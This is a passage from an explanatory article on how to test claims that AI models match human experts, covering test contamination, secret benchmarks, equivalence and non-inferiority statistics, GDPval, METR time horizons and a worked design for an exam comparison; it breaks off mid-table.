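AI models have also scored high on new contests, but these took place before the models came out, so the training data could in principle have included the questions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 95% on AIME 2025 and 88% on HMMT 2025, both held that February. The top 1% of human participants got 84% and 67%. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 97% on the February 2026 AIME and HMMT, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project.

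Contamination can't explain the project's results on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, because the researchers used models that were available at the time of the contest. The organisers agreed to accept six sets of AI solutions, and the official jury marked them, knowing that an AI had written them. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, with additional software to guide its work, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants.

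Few contests are still hard enough to challenge the best models, so MathArena also takes questions from new research papers. It turns off web search for these questions because the papers contain the answers, even though a mathematician would normally be able to search.

### Keeping the test secret

A sequestered test is one that the organisers never release. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme of such tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same metrics. It plans to publish a leaderboard with a measure of uncertainty for each score.

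The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few datasets shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. NIST hopes to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gave August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

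Keeping a test secret has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and Balunovic and colleagues complain that the creators of some private benchmarks have given certain companies access. A test also stops being fully secret once a company's model takes it over the internet, because the company receives the questions. Zhang and colleagues had to accept this risk with GSM1k, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. Even if a test never leaks, developers who can submit one version after another and see each score can repeatedly tune their models to it.

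NIST's road map covers only AI models, not people. Its tests could show that a model's score doesn't come from remembered items, but a claim that the model matches people would also need human scores on the same secret data.

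## Which statistical test can show a match?

After researchers give an AI and a suitable group of people the same secret test items under the same conditions, they need a rule for deciding whether the scores match. A common rule is to run a significance test and report a match if the difference is not significant.

This rule gives researchers who want to report a match a reason to test fewer items. Suppose experts get 70% of a large pool of items right and the AI would get only 60%. If researchers test the AI on 30 of those items and compare its score with 70%, they will find no significant difference more than 80% of the time. With 1,000 items, they would almost always find one.

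The test starts by assuming that there is no difference, then measures the evidence against that assumption. If there is too little data to provide such evidence, the test won't reject the assumption, but that is not evidence that the assumption is true.

### Microsoft's translation claim

The best-known case is in machine translation. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators. They considered two definitions of parity. Under the first, a bilingual person judges the machine and human translations to be equivalent in quality. The second, which they adopted, requires only "no statistically significant difference" between the quality scores of the machine and human translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) pointed out in *Has Machine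 Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the second definition doesn't require.

Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and scored its translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's top system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5, with at least 1,827 scores for each. The difference wasn't significant, so the system had reached parity.

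The same study shows how unstable this definition is. Hassan and colleagues ran the evaluation three times on the same sentences. They also compared their systems with translations that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. Microsoft's systems were significantly better than the corrected translations in the first round, but not in the second or third. By this definition, the systems reached parity with the corrected translations in those two rounds, but not when all three rounds were pooled, because with more data they were significantly better again.

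The number of scores also overstated the evidence. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found that the scores covered only 181 different sentences, with about nine scores each. Of those sentences, 89 had been written in English and translated into Chinese before the system translated them back, which is thought to be easier than translating text originally written in Chinese. The professionals led by 67.1 to 64.3 on the 92 sentences that were originally Chinese, while the system led by 73.8 to 70.0 on the other 89, so the tie came from averaging two opposite gaps. The sentences came from an annual translation contest. The published version of the analysis, *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020), reports that the contest stopped using back-translated text in 2019.

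Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to choose between the system's translation and the human one. When the translators judged how well single sentences conveyed the Chinese, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 judgements, excluding ties, and the difference wasn't significant. For whole articles they preferred it in 104 of 178, which was significant. In one article the system had translated the name of an app in three different ways, an error that nobody could spot by judging sentences one at a time, however many they judged. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance test suggests, because four translators judged the same 55 articles and the test treated their judgements as independent. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) also re-examined the claim and reported problems with the quality of Microsoft's dataset.

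Graham and colleagues then repeated the evaluation with about 900 sentences, all originally Chinese, and let the crowd workers see the rest of each document. The professionals scored 80.3 and the system 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also rated whole documents, and the professionals again scored higher, 78.9 to 76.0. This difference wasn't significant, but there were only 106 to 114 documents on each side. Under Microsoft's definition, the same system would have reached parity on documents but not on sentences.

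A test's power is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Graham and colleagues calculate that if one side's translations would score higher 56% of the time, a test with 55 documents has a power of about 19%, while a test with 385 has a power of about 82%. They add that their result concerns one system and doesn't show that machine translation in general performs worse than people.

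### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Better tests reverse the starting assumption. Let *D* be the AI's expected score minus people's, and let Δ be the margin, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Researchers fix the margin before they see the data.

| Claim | What the data must rule out | Where the interval for *D* must lie |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the AI is better | *D* ≤ 0 | Above 0 |
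| Non-inferiority: the AI is not worse by Δ or more | *D* ≤ −Δ | Above −Δ |
| Equivalence: the difference is smaller than Δ in both directions | *D* ≤ −Δ and *D* ≥ Δ | Between −Δ and Δ |

Each test assumes that the claim is false until the data show otherwise, so a small study usually ends without a match.

The standard method for showing equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Let *d* be the observed difference, SE its standard error, and Δ the margin. The first test succeeds if (*d* + Δ)/SE is greater than 1.645, which rules out an AI that is worse by the margin or more. The second succeeds if (Δ − *d*)/SE is greater than 1.645, which rules out an AI that is better by that much. Both tests must succeed, so researchers don't need to correct for running two. Because each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, which leaves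 5% at each end, lies between −Δ and Δ.

An AI can score significantly worse than people and still be statistically equivalent to them. Suppose a very large study finds that the AI scores one point lower, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to −0.5. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant, but it falls within an equivalence margin of five points, so the difference is too small to matter.

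Most people who say that AI matches experts mean that it is at least as good, and the right test for that is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test is needed when a higher score would also be a failure. For example, if an exam board used an AI to estimate how hard new items are for students, an AI that did much better than students would mislead the board.

### A worked example

Fifty experts average 70% on a 200-item test, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and an AI scores 72%. The standard error of the experts' mean is 12/√50, or 1.7 points, and the AI's is √(0.72 × 0.28/200), or 3.2 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is 2 ± 1.645 × 3.6, or −3.9 to +7.9 points.

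With a margin of five points, the AI is non-inferior, because the whole interval lies above −5. It isn't superior, because the interval includes zero. It isn't equivalent either, because it could be almost eight points better than the experts.

The AI barely passes the non-inferiority test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends a stricter 95% interval for these tests. Here that interval runs from −5.1 to +9.1, and the AI just fails. Researchers therefore need to set both the margin and the confidence level in advance.

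This study couldn't have shown equivalence at any AI score near 72%. The 90% interval extends 5.9 points on each side of the observed difference, so it would go past the five-point margin even if the scores were identical.

### Pairing by item

The calculation treated the AI's score and the experts' average as unrelated, but both come from the same 200 items, so researchers can compare them item by item. To do this, they subtract the experts' success rate on each item from the AI's result (1 or 0), and calculate the standard error from the 200 differences. The variance of those differences is

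σ_A² + σ_H² − 2*r*σ_Aσ_H,

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the AI's results across items, σ_H is that of the experts' success rates, and *r* is the correlation between them.

Suppose σ_A is 0.45 and σ_H is 0.25. With pairing, the standard error of the difference, including the uncertainty from the choice of experts, is about 3.2 points if *r* is 0.5 and 4.0 if *r* is zero, compared with 3.6 in the original calculation. The error can be larger with pairing because the original calculation left out σ_H, as though the experts would average 70% on any form, and pairing includes it. Here pairing gives a smaller error only if *r* is above about 0.28, which means that the AI and the experts must tend to find the same items hard.

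For two similar models, the gain from pairing can be large. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. Typically, one version was right and the other wrong on only 14% of MMLU items. The variance of the differences roughly equals this disagreement rate, so pairing cuts the number of items needed by a factor of 3.6.

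The gain from pairing would be much smaller in MedConceal, where clinicians and Doctor-R1 each succeeded with 128 of 300 simulated patients. For 130 of the patients (43%), only one side succeeded, and at that rate pairing reduces the number of patients needed by only about 11%. Even with pairing, the 90% interval for the difference extends about six percentage points on either side of zero, so the tie doesn't establish equivalence with a five-point margin.

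### How many items are enough?

The approximate number of items for a non-inferiority test is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)²σ²/Δ².

The 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power if the AI is exactly as good as people. For an AI that gets about 72% right, σ is 0.45. The test then needs about 501 items for a five-point margin and about 3,130 for a two-point margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of items.

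The formula also works in reverse. A test with 77 items, the length of the LSAT form on which Kimi got a perfect score, supports a margin of only about 13 points for an AI with this σ. (An AI that gets nearly everything right has a smaller σ, so it needs fewer items.)

If the AI is really two points worse than people, it has only three points to spare within a five-point margin, and the test needs about 1,390 items. If it is two points better, about 256 items are enough.

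The formula leaves out human sampling error because it treats the human average as exactly known. In the worked example, that average has a standard error of 1.7 points. Allowing for this error without pairing raises the number of items needed for a five-point margin from 501 to about 1,740. For a two-point margin, 50 experts would be too few however long the test was. Researchers would need at least 223.

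Showing equivalence requires more data than showing non-inferiority because the test must rule out the AI being either worse or better than humans by more than the margin. For 80% power when there is no true difference, 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the sample-size formula, and a five-point margin needs about 694 items. Singh uses 0.842 for equivalence, which gives 60% power rather than the 80% he reports. For example, his figure of 2,164 MMLU items for a two-point margin should be about 3,000.

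### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether two systems count as equivalent. *Humains-Junior* (2025) compares a small language model with GPT-4o on 500 factual questions. GPT-4o was 0.8 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −2.5 to +4.1, so the two models are equivalent with a five-point margin but not with a three-point one. The scores were close overall, but the three AI judges that marked the answers disagreed. Claude's marks significantly favoured GPT-4o, GPT's significantly favoured the small model, and Gemini's did not clearly favour either.

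The strongest reason for choosing a particular margin is the harm that mistakes would cause. If an AI reads 10,000 scans a year, a five-point margin allows up to 500 more mistakes than people would make. That might be acceptable if a doctor checks every result, but not if a mistake means a missed cancer. For a tool that sorts office email, a five-point margin may be stricter than necessary. A percentage also counts all mistakes equally, so if some are much more dangerous than others, researchers need a separate margin for those.

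Another guide to choosing the margin is the spread of experts' scores. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 12 points, so if scores follow a bell curve, an expert five points below average is at about the 34th percentile and would still be considered competent. If the standard deviation were four points, that expert would be at about the 11th percentile, and a five-point margin could count an AI as a match even if it scored below almost 90% of experts. The margin should also be smaller than the gap between experts and novices, or a novice could pass as a match for an expert.

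Disagreement among experts can be a poor basis for a margin, though. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, who label data. It bases the margin on how much agreement normally varies between groups of annotators. This avoids an arbitrary number and makes sense if the existing variation is acceptable. But the more inconsistent the annotators are, the easier they are for the model to match.

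Justifying a margin by comparing it with some other gap has a similar weakness. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a five-point margin to test whether eight models that it groups together are equivalent, on the grounds that another group differs from them by 30 to 48 points. This shows that five points is relatively small, but not that it is harmless. The study repeats its tests with margins of three and seven points, which lets readers see how much the results depend on the margin.

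The people who will rely on the result should agree on the margin before the test, whatever the reason for choosing it. A hospital and a software company may well want different margins, and once the scores are known, each will know which margin suits it. But when Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, none had a numerical margin set in advance.

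### Reverse engineers and a one-point margin

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) set a margin for comparing AI with people at software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Nine AI models analysed two programs, five times each, and a seven-point rubric measured how much they understood.

The human scores came from an earlier study with 48 participants. For each program, the researchers used the ten people with the most rubric points per unit of time as the reference group, but compared the models with them on points alone. An AI counted as non-inferior if the data ruled out a deficit of one point or more. The researchers chose this margin because one point is a single rubric item, and even skilled people sometimes miss one. They used a one-sided Welch test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads,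 and corrected for running 18 tests.

| | Average on first program | Average on second program | Non-inferior on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | No |

The other five models averaged 3.6 or less on both programs, too low to pass on either.

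One point is a wide margin for this cohort. The top ten had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points on the first program, so a person one point below their average would be near the bottom of the group. But the 28 people in the middle of the ranking scored more than two points below the top ten on both programs, so the margin still separates the top ten from the middle group. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, each of the three successful models would also have passed with a margin of about two-thirds of a point, without the correction for multiple tests.

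Doria and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a group. The group was non-inferior on the second program, but on the first it averaged 5.2 points, and the data couldn't rule out a deficit of 2.2 points. The study therefore supports a claim about three named models, but not about leading AI models as a class. It also covers only two programs.

### Three tests of a seizure detector

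Sometimes there is no answer key, and experts' judgements are the only standard. Seizures in newborns often have no visible signs, so doctors look for them in recordings of brain activity, and the doctors don't always agree. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, compared three kinds of test for whether an AI seizure detector performs like an expert.

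The substitution test replaces each expert with the AI in turn and measures how much the group's agreement changes, usually with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The AI passes if the data rule out a fall in agreement larger than the margin. In the consensus test, researchers calculate one confidence interval for the agreement among the experts and another for the AI's agreement with the majority. The AI passes if the intervals overlap or the AI's interval is higher. The pairwise test treats each expert's answers in turn as correct and scores the AI and the other experts against them. The AI passes if it falls behind the other experts by no more than a margin based on the differences between experts.

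Kljajic and colleagues tried nine variants of these tests on 116 simulated datasets, each with 30 raters. Some raters were accurate "experts" and the rest were designed to be inaccurate. A good test should pass the experts and fail the others. The accuracy figures below give more weight to datasets with more experts.

| Test | Accuracy across four groups of datasets |
|---|---|
| Substitution, averaged over all experts (Fleiss' kappa) | 96% to 99% |
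| Consensus (Fleiss' kappa) | 84% to 88% |
| Pairwise | 66% to 69% |
| Passing everybody | 66% |

The pairwise test was hardly better than passing everybody. One likely reason is that its margin comes from the most extreme difference between any two raters, so a few poor raters can make it very wide. The substitution test's results depended on how many experts the AI had to be able to replace. A variant that required only one passed nearly everyone, while a variant that required success for each expert rejected many genuine experts.

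Kljajic and colleagues then applied the tests to a real detector from 2019, using three experts' markings of recordings from 79 babies. An earlier study had reported that this detector was non-inferior to experts by another criterion. It clearly failed the averaged substitution test, because the data were consistent with a fall in kappa of 0.176, which exceeds the margin of 0.077. But it passed the consensus test, so whether it could be called equivalent to experts depended on the choice of test.

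The consensus test has the same flaw as Microsoft's definition of parity. It is easier to pass with fewer recordings, because both confidence intervals get wider and are more likely to overlap.

The averaged substitution test performed best, but its margin has a related flaw. Kljajic and colleagues calculate the margin by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the data and measuring how much the experts' agreement varies between them. That variation shrinks as the dataset grows. With four times as many recordings, the margin would be about half as large, even though the experts would disagree just as often and a missed seizure would do just as much harm.

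## Does a matching score show a matching ability outside the test?

Exams are useful because people who do well on them tend to do well at related things the exams don't test. A law graduate who can answer questions on contracts can usually also read a lease, follow a client's story and notice that a document is missing. The exam doesn't test most of these skills, but people develop them alongside the tested ones through legal training and ordinary adult life.

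For people, researchers can measure how strongly exam scores are linked to performance at work. Suppose exam scores average 70 and supervisors' ratings of the same people's work average 50, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the two correlate at 0.5. The best prediction of someone's rating from an exam score *x* is 50 + 0.5(*x* − 70), so a person who scores 90 should get a rating of about 60.

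The 0.5 in the formula comes from data on people, which is why Sühr and colleagues object to predicting an AI's performance this way. An AI that scores 90 on the test might do work that deserves a 40, because it never asks the client anything, or an 80, because it also knows tax law and accounting.

Real systems have departed from the human pattern in both directions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol got 94.6% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system finds its way through unfamiliar environments. A scientist who got 94.6% on GPQA Diamond would presumably do far better on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra then got 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a rise of just 1.4 points, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run, which may account for some of the rise on that test.

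Theoretical physics provides an example in the other direction. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved research problems in black-hole physics, fluid flow and quantum matter. A physicist's success in one of these areas would be a poor reason to expect success in the others, since a specialist in one area often doesn't know the vocabulary of another.

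To find out what an AI's exam score predicts about its work, researchers first need tasks sampled from that work in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The journal cases in Microsoft's diagnosis study don't meet this requirement, because the journal picks cases for their difficulty. Judges then have to assess the results without knowing which are the AI's. Researchers also need an exam score and a work score for many AI systems, because a single system that does well on both doesn't show that the scores are correlated.

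### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) meets the first two requirements better than any exam does. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and the finished product.

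For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the occupation compared an AI's work with the professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

The "wins or ties" measure favors the AI because it counts a tie as a full win. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a system exactly as good as the professionals will win or tie 55%, not 50%. Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it was still behind the professionals.

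The judging is also noisy, as two experts agreed only 71% of the time. If one product is always better and every expert has the same chance of spotting it, that chance must be about 82% to produce 71% agreement. An AI whose work was always worse would then still win about 18% of comparisons. Noise pulls results towards 50%, which makes a weak system look closer to people than it is. The blinding was imperfect too, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

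By April 2026 the figures were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noisy judging can't explain a result so far above 50%, and GPT-5.5 could have lost more often than it won only if more than two-thirds of its comparisons were ties. If experts did the judging, as in the original study, the result supports the claim that GPT-5.5's product is usually at least as good as an experienced professional's on well-specified digital tasks from these occupations. The professionals had records of promotion and recognition, so the average member of their occupation might have been easier to match.

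The main criticism of GDPval is that its tasks are fully explained and allow only one attempt. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* raised it when the benchmark came out. In an office, someone has to find out what the client wants, which spreadsheet is current and whom to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues concede this, and they leave out tasks that depend on talking to people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. People would presumably do worse with less information too, so the experiment doesn't show how far GPT-5 fell behind them.

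Plenty of work does arrive as a clear assignment, and experts rated GDPval's 220 tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the job. The benchmark can therefore show that AI matches people at such assignments. Whether AI could hold the job also depends on everything else the job involves.

A win rate also counts a slightly weaker product and a disastrous one as the same loss. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or worse and about 3% catastrophic, a rating that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Nobody rated the professionals' products this way, so we don't know whether people make fewer such mistakes.

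Checking the AI's work also takes time. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, making it 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a product, and GPT-5's product beat the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task whenever the AI's version isn't better, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the whole process only 1.12 times faster than the professional working alone. At an 80% win rate, with the other figures unchanged, the expected time would be 194 minutes, less than half of what the professional needs alone.

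### Do exam scores predict work scores among AI systems?

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which AI models judge the work and each system gets an Elo rating, as in chess. A system rated *d* points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, says the June 2026 version set the rating of the human experts' work at about 1000.

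OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) prints these ratings along with GPQA Diamond scores, which makes a rough check possible.

| System | GPQA Diamond | GDPval-AA v2 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 1760 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 1748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 1600 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.9% | 1593 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 1592 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 1494 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.3% | 962 |

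All seven systems score far above the 70% that experts averaged on GPQA Diamond in their own fields. But their work ratings range from slightly below the human experts' rating to high enough that a system should win nearly 99% of comparisons with the experts. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven systems, and the exam scores are too close together for their order to mean much.

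A wider range of systems would almost certainly show a positive relation. In the original GDPval study, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, a much stronger model on most tests. So exam scores probably separate weak systems from strong ones, but the table suggests they stop being informative near the top, where claims about matching experts usually come from.

The ratings come from AI judges, which may not favor the same work a client would. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating of 962 implies that it should win about 45% of comparisons with experts' work, but in OpenAI's April table, Gemini 3.1 Pro wins or ties 67.3%. Ties explain some of that difference, but the judges and the software around the model probably matter too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 2.1 anchors the scale by setting an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,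 at 1600, so a rating on that scale doesn't by itself show how a model compares with people.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses people's working time as its yardstick. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on many of them. It then fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

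*P*(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If *h* is one hour and β is 0.7, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

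In March 2025 the best horizon was a little under an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That one-hour figure is long out of date. In a later result of a similar kind, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal set of coding tasks with a median estimated human time of 20 hours. If the time estimates are right, the 50% point for those tasks is somewhere beyond 20 hours.

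A horizon supports a claim such as "this model has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person three hours", but it doesn't show that the model is equal to that person. It also depends heavily on who was timed. When METR timed people on real issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model can therefore have a horizon of several hours when measured against newcomers, but well under an hour when measured against the people it would replace.

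Critics object that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This is a decent reply about the trend, but it doesn't show how long a model's time horizon would be on ordinary work that has no scoring program.

### When what a model reports doesn't predict what it does

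Human tests fail most clearly to predict AI behaviour when they measure attitudes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour on related tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For moral values, the models gave advice on dilemmas.

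Models with higher sexism scores on the questionnaires tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, and two other expected relations appeared, at 0.43 and −0.37. These results suggested that the questionnaires worked, but in the 16 models that could do the later tasks, questionnaire scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity.

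Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. Answers can also depend on the test's format. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

The study covered only 17 models, many of them different sizes of the same family. With so few, a correlation needs to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the encouraging correlations could be chance. Each trait also had only one later task, and a different task might have agreed better with the questionnaire.

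Jung and colleagues measured the later behaviour instead of assuming that the link found in people would hold, and the same method can be applied to exams. Their findings don't carry over directly, because exam answers are right or wrong and are a sample of behaviour, while questionnaire answers are a description of it.

### When the test is the task

Sometimes the AI has already done the task in question, so there is no need to extrapolate from a test score. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some pattern has to appear. Mathematicians then verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Since the theorem is proved, a comparison with mathematicians' exam scores would add nothing. Similarly, someone who needs a set of files converted doesn't need a test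 score if the AI's program has converted them correctly.

If an AI system proves a theorem or writes a program that passes its tests, we can say that it completed the task without claiming that it understands what it did. But that success is evidence only about that task. A single proof doesn't show how often the system would succeed on other problems, and a program that passes its tests may still fail on a case they didn't include.

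TheoPhysEval comes close to this kind of evidence, and the number of attempts is known. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems that extend known results with known techniques. In one, a solver has to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and solve them numerically. Each answer is a number or sequence of numbers that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right for an average of $2.33 each. If the problems count as a random sample of such calculations, the exact 95% confidence interval for that score is 89% to almost 100%. They aren't quite a random sample, because the organisers mostly invited contributors they knew.

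Without web search, it still solved 46, including problems that depend on formulas from the research literature. A physicist would have had to look up many of those formulas.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the agents' calculating ability now matches that of world experts. The task result is strong, but no group of physicists took the test, so the claim that an expert would need about a day or less per problem is an estimate. For the black-hole problem, one of the paper's authors took about a day to adapt his own earlier calculation, and the researchers guess that other experts would have needed several days.

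The answer key, which comes from the specialists' own solutions, is the nearest thing to a human score. The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions and realized Astra had been right. On those problems, Astra did better than the specialists who set them. This check would have missed any mistake that Astra and the key shared. Such mistakes are a little more likely because some specialists had also used AI tools on their solutions. A proper comparison would give other specialists a day or two on problems from their own field and mark their answers the same way.

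A claim about research ability again requires extrapolating beyond the test. Physics departments select students by their ability to calculate because people who calculate well tend to have the other abilities research needs. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist also has to construct theories, ask good questions about them and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, which they admit they can't quantify, agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting and are slow to switch to an easier problem when the first one is too hard.

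A graduate student who could solve 49 of these problems, in eleven areas of physics, would be expected to produce remarkable research. As of October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The mathematics problems were already stated and required only a correct proof.

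## How is a defensible comparison designed and reported?

A claim about an exam is easier to support than a claim about a job, but researchers must do much of the work before anyone sees a score. Suppose a team hopes to publish this sentence: "The system is no more than five points below newly licensed professionals on this exam."

The exam in this invented study has 150 items per form, 130 multiple-choice and 20 that need a short written answer. Thirty of the 150 include an exhibit, such as a diagram or a scanned document. The pass mark is a score of 60%.

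### The plan

The researchers first define the terms in the sentence. "The system" is one dated version of one model, with its reasoning mode on and no web search. "On this exam" refers to its expected score on new forms of the exam, not only on the forms in the study. "Newly licensed professionals" are people who passed at the latest sitting, and the researchers invite a random sample of them from the licensing register.

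The licensing board and two employers agree on a five-point margin. Newly licensed people's scores have a standard deviation of about 10, so someone five points below the group's average is at about the 31st percentile. The employers say they would give that person the same supervised work as anyone else. The claim needs a non-inferiority test, and the researchers choose the stricter 95% interval, whose lower end must be above −5.

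They then work out how much data they need. Based on earlier results, they expect the gap between the AI and people to have a standard deviation of 40 points across items. With four forms (600 items) and 240 people, the standard error of the average gap is √(40²/600 + 10²/240), or 1.76 points. The study then has an 81% chance of success if the AI is exactly as good as people, and a 40% chance if it is two points worse. With one form and the same 240 people, the chance would be only 32% for an equally good AI.

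The researchers also state in the plan what would defeat the claim. The usual DIF statistics need a larger group than a single AI, so the researchers will compare the gap on exhibit items with the gap on text-only items. If the interval for either kind lies entirely below −5, they will drop the claim about the whole exam. They post the dated plan publicly before anyone opens the forms.

### The testing

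The exam board supplies four forms that it wrote for future sittings and has never released. The researchers adjust their prompt using old public forms and then make no further changes to it. The AI's developer promises not to store the questions, though the researchers can't verify this.

Sixty people, chosen at random, take each form. They get the official time limit and are paid $400 plus a bonus that rises with their score. The AI takes all four forms five times, in fresh sessions, and its score is the average over the runs. Both the people and the AI get the official instructions, see the exhibits at the same resolution and work without reference materials.

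Software marks the multiple-choice items. For the written answers, staff put the human and AI responses in one format and shuffle them, and two markers judge each answer without knowing its source. A third marker decides the 4% of answers on which the two disagree. When the researchers ask the markers to tell 100 human answers from 100 AI answers, the markers are right 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

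The exam board's equating then adds 1.5 points to scores on Form B and 0.5 to scores on Form D, and subtracts 2 from scores on Form C. This doesn't change the gap between the AI and the people on any form, because both took the same forms, but it allows their scores to be compared with the pass mark.

| Form | People | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.4 | 76.0 | −0.4 |
| B | 75.2 | 76.9 | +1.7 |
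| C | 76.9 | 74.2 | −2.7 |
| D | 75.5 | 73.7 | −1.8 |
| All four | 76.0 | 75.2 | −0.8 |

The 95% interval for the overall difference is −4.2 to +2.6, so the AI passes the planned test. No single form would have been enough, because each form's interval extends almost seven points on either side of its difference. A study using only Form B would have reported that the AI was ahead.

### The check that fails

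The gap is very different on the two kinds of item.

| Items | People | AI | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
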